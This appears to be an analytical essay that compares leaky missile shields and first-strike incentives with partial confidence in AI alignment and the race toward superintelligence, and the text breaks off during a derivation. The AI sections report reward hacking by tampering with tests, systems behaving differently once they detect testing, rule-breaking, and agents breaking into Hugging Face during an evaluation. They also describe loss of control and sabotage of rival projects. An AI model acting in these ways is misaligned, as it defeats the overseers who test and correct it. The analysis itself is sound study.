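# Leaky missile shields and partial confidence in AI alignment: does imperfect safety reward moving first?

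## Nuclear retaliation, missile defense and AI alignment: the background

A missile shield that stops only some incoming warheads may be most useful to the side that attacks first, because that side then faces only the missiles its attack failed to destroy. Critics of American missile defense made this argument in the 1980s. A similar question for artificial intelligence is whether weak assurance that an AI system will stay under control is most useful to the side that builds first. Few writers have compared the two questions, so the comparison rests largely on inference from two separate literatures.

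### Deterrence and the first strike

Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. In the later Cold War, for example, American submarines at sea could still have destroyed Soviet cities if a Soviet attack had wrecked America's airfields and missile silos.

A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, for instance by hitting bomber bases and silos. Retaliation, or a second strike, is the counterattack with whatever forces survive, such as the missiles on a submarine on patrol. Since deterrence depends on the prospect of retaliation, the number of weapons a country owns matters less than the number it would have left after a first strike. A country with a hundred missiles that no enemy can find may therefore deter an attack better than one with a thousand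 in silos that an enemy can hit.

Counterforce targeting means aiming at the enemy's weapons, such as a missile silo in North Dakota, rather than at population centers such as Chicago. Early intercontinental missiles were too inaccurate for this and mainly threatened cities. Later ones were accurate enough to threaten hardened military sites, which made a disarming first strike easier to imagine.

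First-strike stability means that neither side, even in a crisis, sees much to gain from attacking first. Two countries with well-hidden submarines can wait out a false alarm, because neither loses its deterrent by waiting. The United States of the early 1950s was closer to the opposite condition. It kept its bombers and atomic bombs on a few crowded airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground, and its planners thought a good deal about attacking first.

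In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling reached the counterintuitive conclusion that weapons that can hit only an enemy's cities are safer than weapons that can destroy its means of striking back, because only the latter give anyone a reason to strike first. By the same reasoning, a missile shield is also suspect, although it kills nobody, because it too weakens the other side's ability to strike back.

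### The ABM Treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, raised a version of this worry with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967. He argued that missile defenses could drive an arms race and might even provoke a first strike against the country that built them. Kosygin rejected the argument, but the two governments later signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty.

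Its preamble gives two reasons for limiting defenses: to curb the race in offensive arms and to lower the risk of nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains that missile defenses encourage an arms race because a country facing one has an incentive to build enough extra weapons to overwhelm it. The attacker also had a numerical advantage, since a single missile could by then carry several warheads, as many as ten in some designs, and the defender needed an interceptor for each.

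The treaty banned any defense of a country's whole territory. It allowed each party two protected areas, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and closed the base in February 1976 after less than a year of operation. The treaty also banned developing or testing defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

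In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), a speech given on 23 March, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, which opponents called Star Wars, studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Reagan promised to stay within the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and he conceded in the same speech that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like support for an aggressive policy. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, saw them that way and accused Washington of seeking the best way to start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it. Critics of the program added that even a leaky shield might stop the weakened retaliation of an enemy that had already been struck.

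The technology fell well short of what the speech called for. In 1987 the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, concluded that every beam weapon under consideration needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. By 1991 the goal had shrunk from defeating a massive Soviet attack to stopping up to two hundred missiles, and in 1993 the Clinton administration redirected the effort toward shorter-range threats. According to the Center for History and New Media, more than $60 billion had been spent by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

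George W. Bush gave Russia formal notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States was leaving the treaty (*Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2001), and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. In his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002), Bush described the task as defense against limited missile attacks and named terrorists and rogue states as the threat. Critics thought that even a limited defense would raise fears of an American first strike. In May 2025, President Donald Trump revived the idea of a broader national shield when he announced a project called Golden Dome.

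### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Developers of modern AI reward behavior they like and hope the system acquires the right goals, rather than programming those goals directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that these rewards are only stand-ins for what people want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain them. A coding system rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Many different goals can also produce the same good behavior during training, so developers cannot tell from that behavior which goals a system has acquired, and it may act quite differently once people put it to use.

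Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe several routes to it, including a slow one in which economies and armies depend so heavily on AI that switching it off is no longer practical. The route that matters most for a race is one they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next.

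Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an AI researcher that works at about 100 times human pace and whose owners make 10,000 copies of it. Even if all this labor sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The process might end in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and might leave no chance to go back to a safer design after a mistake. They considered loss of control highly likely if the process ran at full speed with the best safeguards available when they wrote.

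Other researchers are less sure. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

AI systems have advanced a great deal since 2023. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues described AI coding agents as already crucial to engineering new AI, and arguably as an early stage of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A few researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, has already arrived, and many others expect it within a decade.

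Control of AI has not clearly kept pace with its capabilities. Frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior in response. Some also knowingly break the rules set for them. The evidence that Rendall and colleagues cite includes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

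### Why developers and states race

Racing means building more capable AI before alignment is solved, and waiting means holding back until it is. Companies are drawn to race partly because better systems bring in customers and investment. Safety work takes time and money that a rival may spend on capability instead. Rendall and colleagues write that developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than developing safe AGI. A developer that would prefer to be careful may therefore cut corners for fear of a less careful rival.

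States also have a security motive. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the familiar premise that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each worries about its rivals' strength. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, a dominance so complete that its rivals would have to accept its will. AI might locate submarines or mobile missile launchers. It might also design a missile defense that removes a rival's ability to strike back, in which case winning an AI race would bring something like the shield Reagan asked for in 1983. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this and argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

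American politicians and officials have begun to describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is less clear whether China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues find little in its public conduct to suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence, and they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which is odd if it is committed to a race. They worry that talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one.

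### Fear of losing control, and the threat of sabotage

A state that races toward superintelligence may lose control of what it creates. The hazard, h, is the probability that racing ends in a catastrophe that harms every side. If officials believe h is close to 1, they see almost no value in a lead over their rivals, because they do not expect to survive to benefit from it. Fear of their own project then partly deters them from racing, as fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

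How strongly the risk of losing control of AI deters officials from racing ahead depends on how much risk they will tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare two precedents. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that figure, and the test went ahead. People who embraced the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" tolerated far more risk, because they considered defeat by an adversary worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who reasoned this way about AI might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

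The paper argues that, without coordination between states, a state's decision to start a recursion depends on the probability of losing control, h. If so, anything that lowers a government's estimate of h, whether or not the evidence justifies it, should make that government less reluctant to start one. This second claim is an inference from the paper's argument, and it is the reason there may be an incentive to race.

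Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence rather than reliance on self-restraint. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. If the state making the bid loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, everyone else is at its mercy. Rivals have a reason to act in either case, which suggests that better alignment would not by itself remove the threat of sabotage.

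The threatened sabotage comes in steps:

- It begins with espionage against the rival's project.
- Covert sabotage follows. Insiders might tamper with training data or with the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and hackers might quietly degrade its training.
- Open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply would come next.
- Beyond these lie physical attacks on datacenters and, in dire circumstances, threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

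The paper claims that this situation already exists by default because the targets are hard to protect. No one can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building a standard facility and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it.

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from the ABM Treaty to keep the standoff stable. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to leave themselves open to each other's missiles, and AI powers should likewise reach understandings not to fortify their datacenters. This analogy compares fortified datacenters to missile shields. The question about partial confidence compares alignment to the shield instead, and that comparison needs its own justification. The paper also recommends a clearly communicated escalation ladder, datacenters far from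 cities, and inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The standoff is meant to be temporary, and states would use the time to build up transparency and verification.

Whether such threats would deter anyone is disputed. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear that cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that either might still take that risk to prevent the other from gaining a decisive advantage, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would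 be left to deter them, which would be dangerously unstable.

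## The argument that an imperfect missile shield rewards striking first

John Pike, who worked on space policy for the Federation of American Scientists, thought engineers could probably build the devices that Reagan's missile shield would need. "I think it's clear we can hit a bullet with a bullet," he said in a panel discussion that Partisan Review (1986) published as *Star Wars*. Making the devices work together while Soviet engineers tried to defeat them was a separate problem. But Pike's main complaint was that a shield that worked fairly well could be more dangerous than no shield at all.

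Hardly anyone in the debate still expected a perfect missile shield. Pike repeated a remark by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, that some missile defenses are desirable but not feasible and the rest are feasible but not desirable. He put Reagan's proposed nationwide shield in the first group. A leaky shield was feasible, and he spent much of the Partisan Review discussion arguing that nobody should want one.

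### The drizzle and the downpour

William Phillips, the magazine's editor, asked why a shield's imperfection should count against it if deterrence still held. Pike replied that Reagan himself had conceded in 1983 that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Pike told the *Star Wars* panel that adding leaky shields to the missiles both sides already had would greatly increase the incentive to attack first.

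After a first strike, the attacker's shield has to stop only the enemy's surviving missiles, and the attack may also have damaged the enemy's shield. A country that waits faces the whole enemy arsenal, and a damaged shield stops too little of it to matter. Pike quoted a saying from the debate: "A leaking umbrella is more effective against a drizzle than a downpour." The downpour is a massive first strike, and the drizzle is what Pike, in the *Star Wars* transcript, called a "ragged and greatly reduced second strike".

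Lionel Abel, another speaker, could not see how shields would create an inequality unless one country's was better than the other's. Pike's answer is that the inequality comes from who attacks first. Two countries with identical shields remain equal to each other, but whichever attacks first suffers much less than the other.

Pike therefore thought that two leaky shields were worse than none. Without defenses, he said, the Soviet Union could do nothing to stop the United States from killing 250 million Soviet people in fifteen minutes. Neither country had a reason to strike first, because neither could prevent the retaliation. If both had leaky shields, the side that struck first might kill 200 million people and the side that struck second only 20 million. Pike reminded the Partisan Review panel that each government would also know the other was looking at the same figures. A government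 that did not want war might then attack because it expected to be attacked.

Phillips objected that a leaky umbrella does not create a downpour. He was right that a shield does not launch missiles. Pike's argument is about what the leaders of two countries would be tempted to do once the countries were close to war. It does not explain why they would come that close.

### The clever briefer

Pike illustrated the temptation with a scene he said was familiar from the literature on nuclear strategy, "or the folklore". A country's leaders have been in a bunker for thirty-six hours during the worst crisis of the nuclear age. They are irritable and do not know what the enemy intends. A colonel comes in to brief them. Could this "clever briefer" offer them a plausible theory of victory, meaning an account of how starting a nuclear war would leave them better off?

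Pike thought that if both sides had leaky shields, a colonel could make a case for striking first. The colonel would compare how many warheads get through when the defender has two interceptors per warhead and when it has ten. He would then show that whoever strikes first can land 5,000 warheads on the enemy and suffer only about 100 in return. In the Partisan Review transcript, going first means 20 million dead and going second means 150 million.

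The briefer's argument works only if the leaders already believe that war is likely. Pike asked earlier in the discussion what political goal could be worth 20 million American lives. No sane leader would choose 20 million deaths over peace, but a leader who saw 150 million deaths as the alternative might accept 20 million. The shield makes a first strike attractive compared with being struck, so the incentive to strike first grows with the fear of attack.

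Pike admitted that nobody has data on how nuclear wars begin. George Chapline, a supporter of missile defense on the *Star Wars* panel, replied that he knew of no argument proving that an incentive to strike first would make war significantly more likely. Bernard Grossman thought the incentive might even do some good, by giving both countries another reason to negotiate cuts to their arsenals.

Pike told the Partisan Review panel that such a shield could also be useful even if no one fired a missile. If the United States could destroy the Soviet Union and survive, though badly hurt, it might frighten the Soviets into backing down in a crisis. He compared this to the American position in the 1950s and credited American superiority with forcing the Soviet Union to withdraw from Cuba in 1962. On this view, a country might value a first-strike advantage mainly as a threat. But the threat works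 only if the rival believes it, and that belief gives the rival a reason to fear waiting.

### A shield that nobody can test

Four physicists had reached a similar conclusion from the engineering two years before the panel was published. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1984) starts with the roughly 10,000 nuclear warheads that each superpower could then commit to a major attack. A handful could devastate a large city, so a shield for the whole country would have to stop nearly all of them.

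The shield would need several layers of defense, and the first mattered most. It would have to destroy missiles during the boost phase, the few minutes in which their rockets are still burning. After that, each missile could release its warheads hidden in balloons, along with as many as 100 identical empty ones, so later layers would face hundreds of thousands of objects. Soviet engineers could also shorten the boost phase or add more missiles, real and fake. The physicists concluded that the shield would fail against a full attack.

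They wrote that a defense that could not stop a full attack "might be quite effective against a weak retaliatory blow" and would therefore be particularly provocative. Like Pike, they thought it would give leaders in a crisis a stronger incentive to strike first to limit their own losses.

Bethe and colleagues also worried that the shield's reliability "would remain a mystery until the fateful moment at which it was attacked". No one could test the whole system realistically without something close to a nuclear war, so its builders would have to rely largely on computer simulation. The battle-management software would have to work the first time, amid nuclear explosions and attacks on its own components.

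This uncertainty would lead the two sides to different estimates. Military planners tend to use worst-case analysis, rating an enemy's capabilities higher than the evidence suggests and their own lower. Bethe and colleagues expected Soviet planners to overestimate the American shield and build more weapons to overcome it. American planners, who knew how fragile the shield was, would see the buildup as an unwarranted threat and respond with more missiles of their own. The physicists thought this would happen even if both countries bought identical shields from a third party.

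Worst-case analysis weakens the temptation Pike described, because a government that doubts its own untested shield should hesitate to risk the country's survival on it. But its rival may assume that the shield works and fear an attack that the owner would never dare to launch. The most dangerous effect of a weak shield may therefore be on the country that does not have it, though this reasoning goes a step beyond what Bethe and colleagues wrote.

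The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2025) describes the same fear in American policy, although it favors stronger defenses. The United States has deliberately left its territory vulnerable to large Russian and Chinese attacks, partly out of concern that protecting it could pressure a rival into striking first during a crisis.

Weapons in orbit would add to the pressure. A laser that could hit a rising missile could also destroy the satellites that warn of an attack. A country that feared for its satellites might plan to launch its missiles as soon as it received a warning, before confirming the warning was real. Bethe and colleagues compared the danger to the mobilizations of 1914, which helped bring on the First World War.

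### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows where the reward for striking first comes from. Suppose that *n* arriving warheads do damage equal to 1 − exp(−*n*/500), on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (complete destruction). The first 500 warheads then destroy about 63 percent of what a country has to lose, and each further 500 destroy the same share of what remains. Suppose also that a shield stops 80 percent of any attack.

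| | Warheads launched | Damage without shield | Damage with shield | Damage the shield prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full first strike | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ragged retaliation | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The shield stops 8,000 warheads in the full first strike, but the 2,000 that get through are enough to destroy nearly everything, so it prevents only 2% of the total possible damage. In the ragged retaliation it stops only 800, but the 200 that get through leave much of the country standing, so it prevents 53%. The same shield therefore protects a country far better if it strikes first than if it is struck first.

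This result depends on the shape of the damage curve. If damage rose in proportion to the number of warheads, from 0.10 at 1,000 to 1.00 at 10,000, the shield would be worth more to the side that waited. It would prevent 0.80 of damage for that side and only 0.08 for the side that struck first. Pike's argument holds only if the first few hundred warheads do most of the harm.

That is a fair description of nuclear war. Pike's own figures follow such a curve, since increasing the number of warheads fiftyfold, from 100 to 5,000, kills only seven and a half times as many people. Fetter (1994), in *Strategic Defenses*, gives similar evidence from studies of civilian casualties. If an attack would already kill tens of millions, making it one-third more destructive raises deaths by only 5 to 12 percent.

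The example's choice of 1,000 retaliating warheads favors the argument, because on this curve a shield that stops 80 percent of warheads prevents the most damage at about that number. Against 3,000 warheads it would reduce damage by 0.30, and against 100, which would do little damage anyway, by 0.14. In each case the shield still helps the attacker more than it helps the victim of a full strike.

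The first strike matters in the example because it reduces the retaliation from 10,000 warheads to 1,000, a number the shield can handle. A comparison with AI would need a danger that moving first makes small enough for imperfect safety to contain.

### Why a ragged attack is easier to stop

A real shield has a limited stock of interceptors, so the percentage of warheads it stops falls once an attack is large enough to use up the stock. Suppose the shield in the example has 800 interceptors and each destroys one warhead. It still stops 80 percent of the ragged retaliation, but now only 8 percent of the full first strike. It prevents 0.53 of damage for the side that strikes first and almost nothing for the side struck first.

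A fixed stock of interceptors also makes the argument less dependent on the damage curve. Even if damage rose in proportion to the number of warheads that landed, the country that struck first would avoid 80 percent of the harm from retaliation, while the other country would avoid only 8 percent of the harm from the first strike.

Fetter identified further reasons why a shield does better against retaliation. He was writing about the limited American shield proposed after the Cold War, which was to stop accidental launches, unauthorized launches and small attacks by other countries. Planners wanted it to handle, for example, every missile that a rogue commander could fire from one Russian submarine. Many people assumed that a system built to stop 100 warheads could do little against a Russian retaliation many times larger. Fetter showed why that assumption was wrong:

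- **Location.** Interceptors in orbit cover the whole Earth, so only some of them can reach missiles that all rise from one place. If Russia launched from its bases across the country instead, about six times as many land-based missiles would come within range during the boost phase.
- **Timing.** An attacker can plan a simultaneous launch, but a country that has just suffered a nuclear strike may not be able to. Delays give more interceptors time to move into position. If submarines spread over two or three patrol areas fired slowly, the shield might destroy eight to sixteen times as many of their missiles as its designers had planned for.
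- **Spare shots.** Suppose that each of two layers can engage 100 warheads and destroys 90 percent of those it engages. Against 100 warheads, the first layer destroys 90 and leaves the second only 10 targets, of which it destroys nine. Against a larger attack both layers have plenty of targets, and they destroy 180 in total.

The last effect is larger if each layer needs to fire three interceptors at every warhead to stop 90 percent of them. In a large attack, the defender can instead fire one at each of three warheads. More of the shots miss, but none goes to a warhead that another interceptor has already destroyed. In Fetter's example, a shield built to stop 99 warheads out of 100 could stop about 320 out of 600.

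A thin shield would not help a country much against a rival that struck first with thousands of warheads at once. Pike's argument therefore depends as much on the retaliation being "ragged" as on its being "reduced". Striking first makes the rival's retaliation smaller, slower and harder to coordinate, which gives a thin shield more chances to stop it.

### Measuring the incentive

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, tried to measure how strongly different arsenals reward attacking first. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) treated first-strike stability as depending on whether each superpower believes that the other has a reason to attack. An arsenal can therefore undermine stability even if its owner does not intend to attack. They considered stability a more demanding test than deterrence, because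 a country that is deterred in ordinary times may still prefer to attack if it thinks the other side is about to.

*First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) expresses this idea as an index. For each side, it divides the cost of going first by the cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 can mean that neither side gains from going first, while an index close to 0 means that going first has a far lower cost than going second.

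Counting only the damage that a country suffers itself, the worked example gives these values:

- With no shields, going first costs 0.86 and going second costs 1.00. Each side's ratio is 0.86, and the index is about 0.75.
- If only one side has a shield, its ratio falls to 0.34 while the other's stays at 0.86. The index is about 0.29.
- If both sides have shields, both ratios are 0.34 and the index is about 0.11.

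On this measure two leaky shields are worse than one, and one is worse than none, as Pike's argument implies.

Suppose that a country's leaders want only to minimize damage to their own country, and that waiting will bring either peace, with no damage, or an enemy first strike. Striking first then reduces the expected damage whenever the probability of an enemy strike is higher than the ratio for a single country. In the example, this threshold falls from 86 percent without shields to 34 percent with leaky shields on both sides. On the clever briefer's figures, 20 million deaths against 150 million, it would be only 13 percent.

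Each side can also work out that the other's threshold has fallen, so it should expect an attack sooner. That expectation may push it over its own threshold. The ratios show how little suspicion would start this process, but not how likely it is to start.

Kent and Thaler's full cost function includes a second term. It counts the damage a country suffers and also the damage it fails to do to its enemy. The second term may seem strange, but a government that relies on retaliation for deterrence cares whether the retaliation would work. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a technical note from Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes a cost of this kind as

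cost = (damage to oneself + *L* × damage not done to the enemy) / (1 + *L*)

where *L* is the weight a government gives to hurting its enemy. If *L* is 0, only its own losses matter. With *L* at 0.5, the index in the worked example is about 0.66 without shields and 0.07 with shields on both sides. Including the second term makes the shields look slightly worse, because they also frustrate the retaliation of the side that waited.

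Canavan uses the same type of damage curve as the worked example and calls it plausible but not unique. He also warns that damage to oneself and damage to an enemy fall on different people, so adding them together is not a formally sound basis for either side's decisions. An index of this kind can show whether a shield raises or lowers the incentive to strike first, and roughly by how much, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.07 means little.

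His model contains no missile shields, but its results support the general reasoning behind Pike's argument. He gave each side 1,000 vulnerable missiles and varied the number of warheads on each. With one warhead per missile, neither side gained much by going first. With three, an attacker could destroy several enemy missiles for each one it fired, and the cost of going first fell to about 60 percent of the cost of going second. More accurate warheads increased the advantage. Anything that weakens retaliation makes striking first more attractive, and a leaky shield is one of several things that do.

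The worked example leaves out an opposing effect by assuming that the victim's shield saves none of the victim's missiles. If the shield saved enough missiles to increase the retaliation from 1,000 warheads to 3,000, the index with two shields would be about 0.51 rather than 0.11. At about 4,700 warheads, the index would return to 0.75, its value without shields.

Defending missile silos may have a very different effect from defending cities. Bethe and colleagues accepted that a fairly leaky defense of silos could work, because a formidable retaliatory force would remain even if most silos were destroyed. They objected to extending the defense to the whole country.

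### How thin a shield would have to be

Kent and Thaler applied their method to the missile defenses the United States was considering at the end of the Cold War. They concluded that first-strike stability was robust at the time, but that a nationwide missile defense would generally erode it if either superpower built one to compete with the other's offensive forces. This supports Pike's view of the direction of the effect, but it does not show that the shields then under discussion would have brought the two countries close to war, because stability was strong to begin with.

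Their third conclusion, more favorable to missile defense, was that American and Soviet shields might be made strong enough to stop an accidental launch, an unauthorized launch or an attack by a third country, but too weak to undermine stability. In the worked example, if each side had only 100 interceptors and each interceptor destroyed one warhead, 900 of the 1,000 warheads in a ragged retaliation would still arrive, and the index would fall only from 0.75 to 0.70.

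Phase I, the first planned stage of the American shield, seemed to Kent and Thaler to exceed that level. They also concluded that any move from a balance based on offense to one based on defense would depend on both sides keeping effective bomber forces. Bombers could still retaliate after a first strike because a shield against ballistic missiles does not stop them. In an earlier RAND study, *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) had found that a stable path to strong defenses was possible if the defenses themselves could survive an attack.

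Fetter doubted that a useful shield could be thin enough to leave retaliation largely intact. He assumed that a defense against accidental launches had to stop 99 percent of a small attack, because the public would regard it as a failure if even one city were destroyed. The 100 interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed could not do that. He estimated that the smallest adequate system would need about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground. A system of that size, he argued, would also stop a great deal of retaliation.

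He calculated its effect on the smaller arsenals that Washington and Moscow had agreed to in the early 1990s. If the United States attacked without warning while Russian forces were on normal peacetime alert, Russia would have about 830 warheads left to fire in retaliation, and fewer than 30 would get through the shield. Those warheads could kill 5 to 10 million Americans if Russia aimed them at the most crowded cities. Without the shield, the retaliation could kill 60 to 100 million.

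The result was less dramatic when a crisis had already put forces on alert, because more bombers and submarines would escape the first strike. The shield would cut the explosive power of the retaliation by more than half, but the remainder could still kill 50 to 100 million people. Bombers would deliver most of that remainder, which fits Kent and Thaler's emphasis on them. This weakens the clever briefer's case, because the crisis that brings him into the bunker would probably also put the enemy's forces on alert. Fetter still thought that military planners, who tend to assume the worst, might find even this retaliation uncomfortably small.

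The shield's effect would grow as arsenals shrank. Fetter thought that if each side had only 500 warheads, the shield might stop retaliation completely, and he concluded that limited defenses were incompatible with further cuts in nuclear weapons. China's force was already that small, and only a few of its land-based missiles could reach the United States, so a shield too thin to worry Russia might still leave China unable to retaliate.

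## The case that imperfect missile defenses do not make war likelier

Pike's argument holds only if the attacker can count on destroying most of the enemy's missiles. Supporters of missile defense replied that even a leaky shield removes that confidence, because the attacker can no longer tell which targets will survive. They also thought the critics had shown only that a shield gives a country some reason to strike first, which is far from showing that it makes war likelier.

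### The attacker's doubts

Keith Payne, a defense analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, made the argument about doubt in a 1986 article, "The Deterrence Requirement for Defense". A copy is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, in the White House folder *Strategic Defense Initiative I (2 of 8)*. Payne believed that Soviet doctrine relied on a surprise attack that would quickly destroy the enemy's will and ability to fight. Soviet leaders feared a long, indecisive war because their revolution had grown out of one. He thought even a limited American shield could deter them, because they could no longer expect a quick victory.

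Part of the effect would come from secrecy. Payne noted that several hundred American runways were long enough for a lightly loaded B-52 bomber, and that the Soviet Union could destroy undefended runways with few warheads. The United States would defend only some of the runways and keep secret which ones, an approach planners called preferential defense.

An example with invented numbers shows how much secrecy could help. Suppose there are 300 runways, one warhead destroys an undefended runway, and the defender has 100 interceptors that never miss. The defender assigns five interceptors to each of 20 runways. To be sure of destroying every runway, an attacker who knows which 20 are defended needs six warheads for each of those and one for each of the others, or 400 in all. Without that knowledge, the attacker needs six for every runway, or 1,800.

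Henry Kissinger, one of the architects of the ABM Treaty, had come to a similar view by 1984. "Anything that magnifies doubt inspires hesitation and adds to deterrence," he wrote in a passage Payne quotes. Kissinger thought that a defense of the population would have to be nearly perfect, but that protecting even half of the country's land-based missiles and air bases would add hugely to deterrence.

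The critics could accept much of this. Bethe and his colleagues had already accepted leaky defenses for missile silos. The main disagreement was over shields for cities, though even there Payne's reasoning was close to Pike's. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. Payne thought this threat was not believable as long as carrying it out could cause 160 million American casualties. A shield over American cities would make it believable, because the United States would suffer less if it escalated. Pike feared this effect, but Payne expected it to keep the peace by deterring a Soviet invasion.

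He also objected to judging stability by comparing the damage two abstract countries would suffer, as the previous section's worked example does. The real countries differed in that only one had distant allies living beside a much larger army.

Neither side could prove its point by counting warheads. In his 1989 RAND study, *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Paul Davis accepted that limited defenses would greatly increase the number of warheads needed for a disarming attack. But he thought such calculations were a better guide to how planners grade arsenals in peacetime than to how nations behave in a crisis. The same doubt applies to calculations that favor Pike.

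### Accidents and small attacks

A shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop one missile launched by mistake. Davis considered a case where a subordinate or a third country fires without authority and leaders conclude that the final war has begun. A shield that limited the damage could make leaders less fatalistic and so less inclined to attack.

In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a similar case about small deliberate attacks. In a war over an American ally, an enemy might fire a handful of missiles at the United States to frighten it into a settlement. If the United States had a strong shield, the enemy would need to fire dozens or hundreds to hit the same targets, and an attack of that size would be much more likely to bring overwhelming retaliation. Peters argues that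 the enemy might then decide not to attack. If he is wrong, though, the attack would be much larger than it would have been without the shield.

Even intercepting a single missile could be dangerous. The United States keeps most of its long-range interceptors in Alaska. Pollack (2017), a nonproliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute, wrote that it would have to fire four or five interceptors toward Russian airspace to stop one North Korean missile. Those that did not hit the missile would fly across Russia or come down inside its airspace, and Russian radars would presumably detect them. Pollack hoped the Russian military would understand what was happening, but noted that false warnings of attack have occurred before.

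### What a first-strike advantage leaves out

Robert Hunter, in an article published alongside Payne's, retold an exchange from the 1960s between two strategists. Herman Kahn reputedly said that a full missile defense could save 50 million lives, and Bernard Brodie answered that to save that many "you've got to have a war". A shield might save many lives in a war and still be a bad idea if it made war more likely.

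On the *Star Wars* panel, George Chapline objected to Pike that nobody had shown that an imperfect missile defense would make war likelier. He accepted that a leaky shield could give one side an incentive to strike first and that critics could call this destabilizing, though he found the word prejudicial. He would have been comfortable with an American shield and no Soviet one, but he expected the Soviet Union to build its own anyway, which would tend to restore a balance in which neither side had an advantage.

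That last point does not address Pike's argument that two equal shields give both sides a reason to strike first. Chapline's main objection is harder to dismiss. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell analyzed crises that remain completely stable even though whoever strikes first has an advantage. He concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that interact to determine whether a crisis is stable.

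A simple calculation shows what else a rational leader needs. The previous section compared the damage from striking first, *F*, with the damage from being struck first, *S*, and assumed that peace costs nothing. A leader may also have to pay a cost, *B*, to end the crisis peacefully, for example by backing down. Backing down is bad but better than nuclear war, so *B* is smaller than *F*. If the enemy will strike with probability *p* when the leader holds back, then holding back has an expected cost of *pS* + (1 − *p*)*B*. Striking is the cheaper choice only if

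*p* > (*F* − *B*) / (*S* − *B*)

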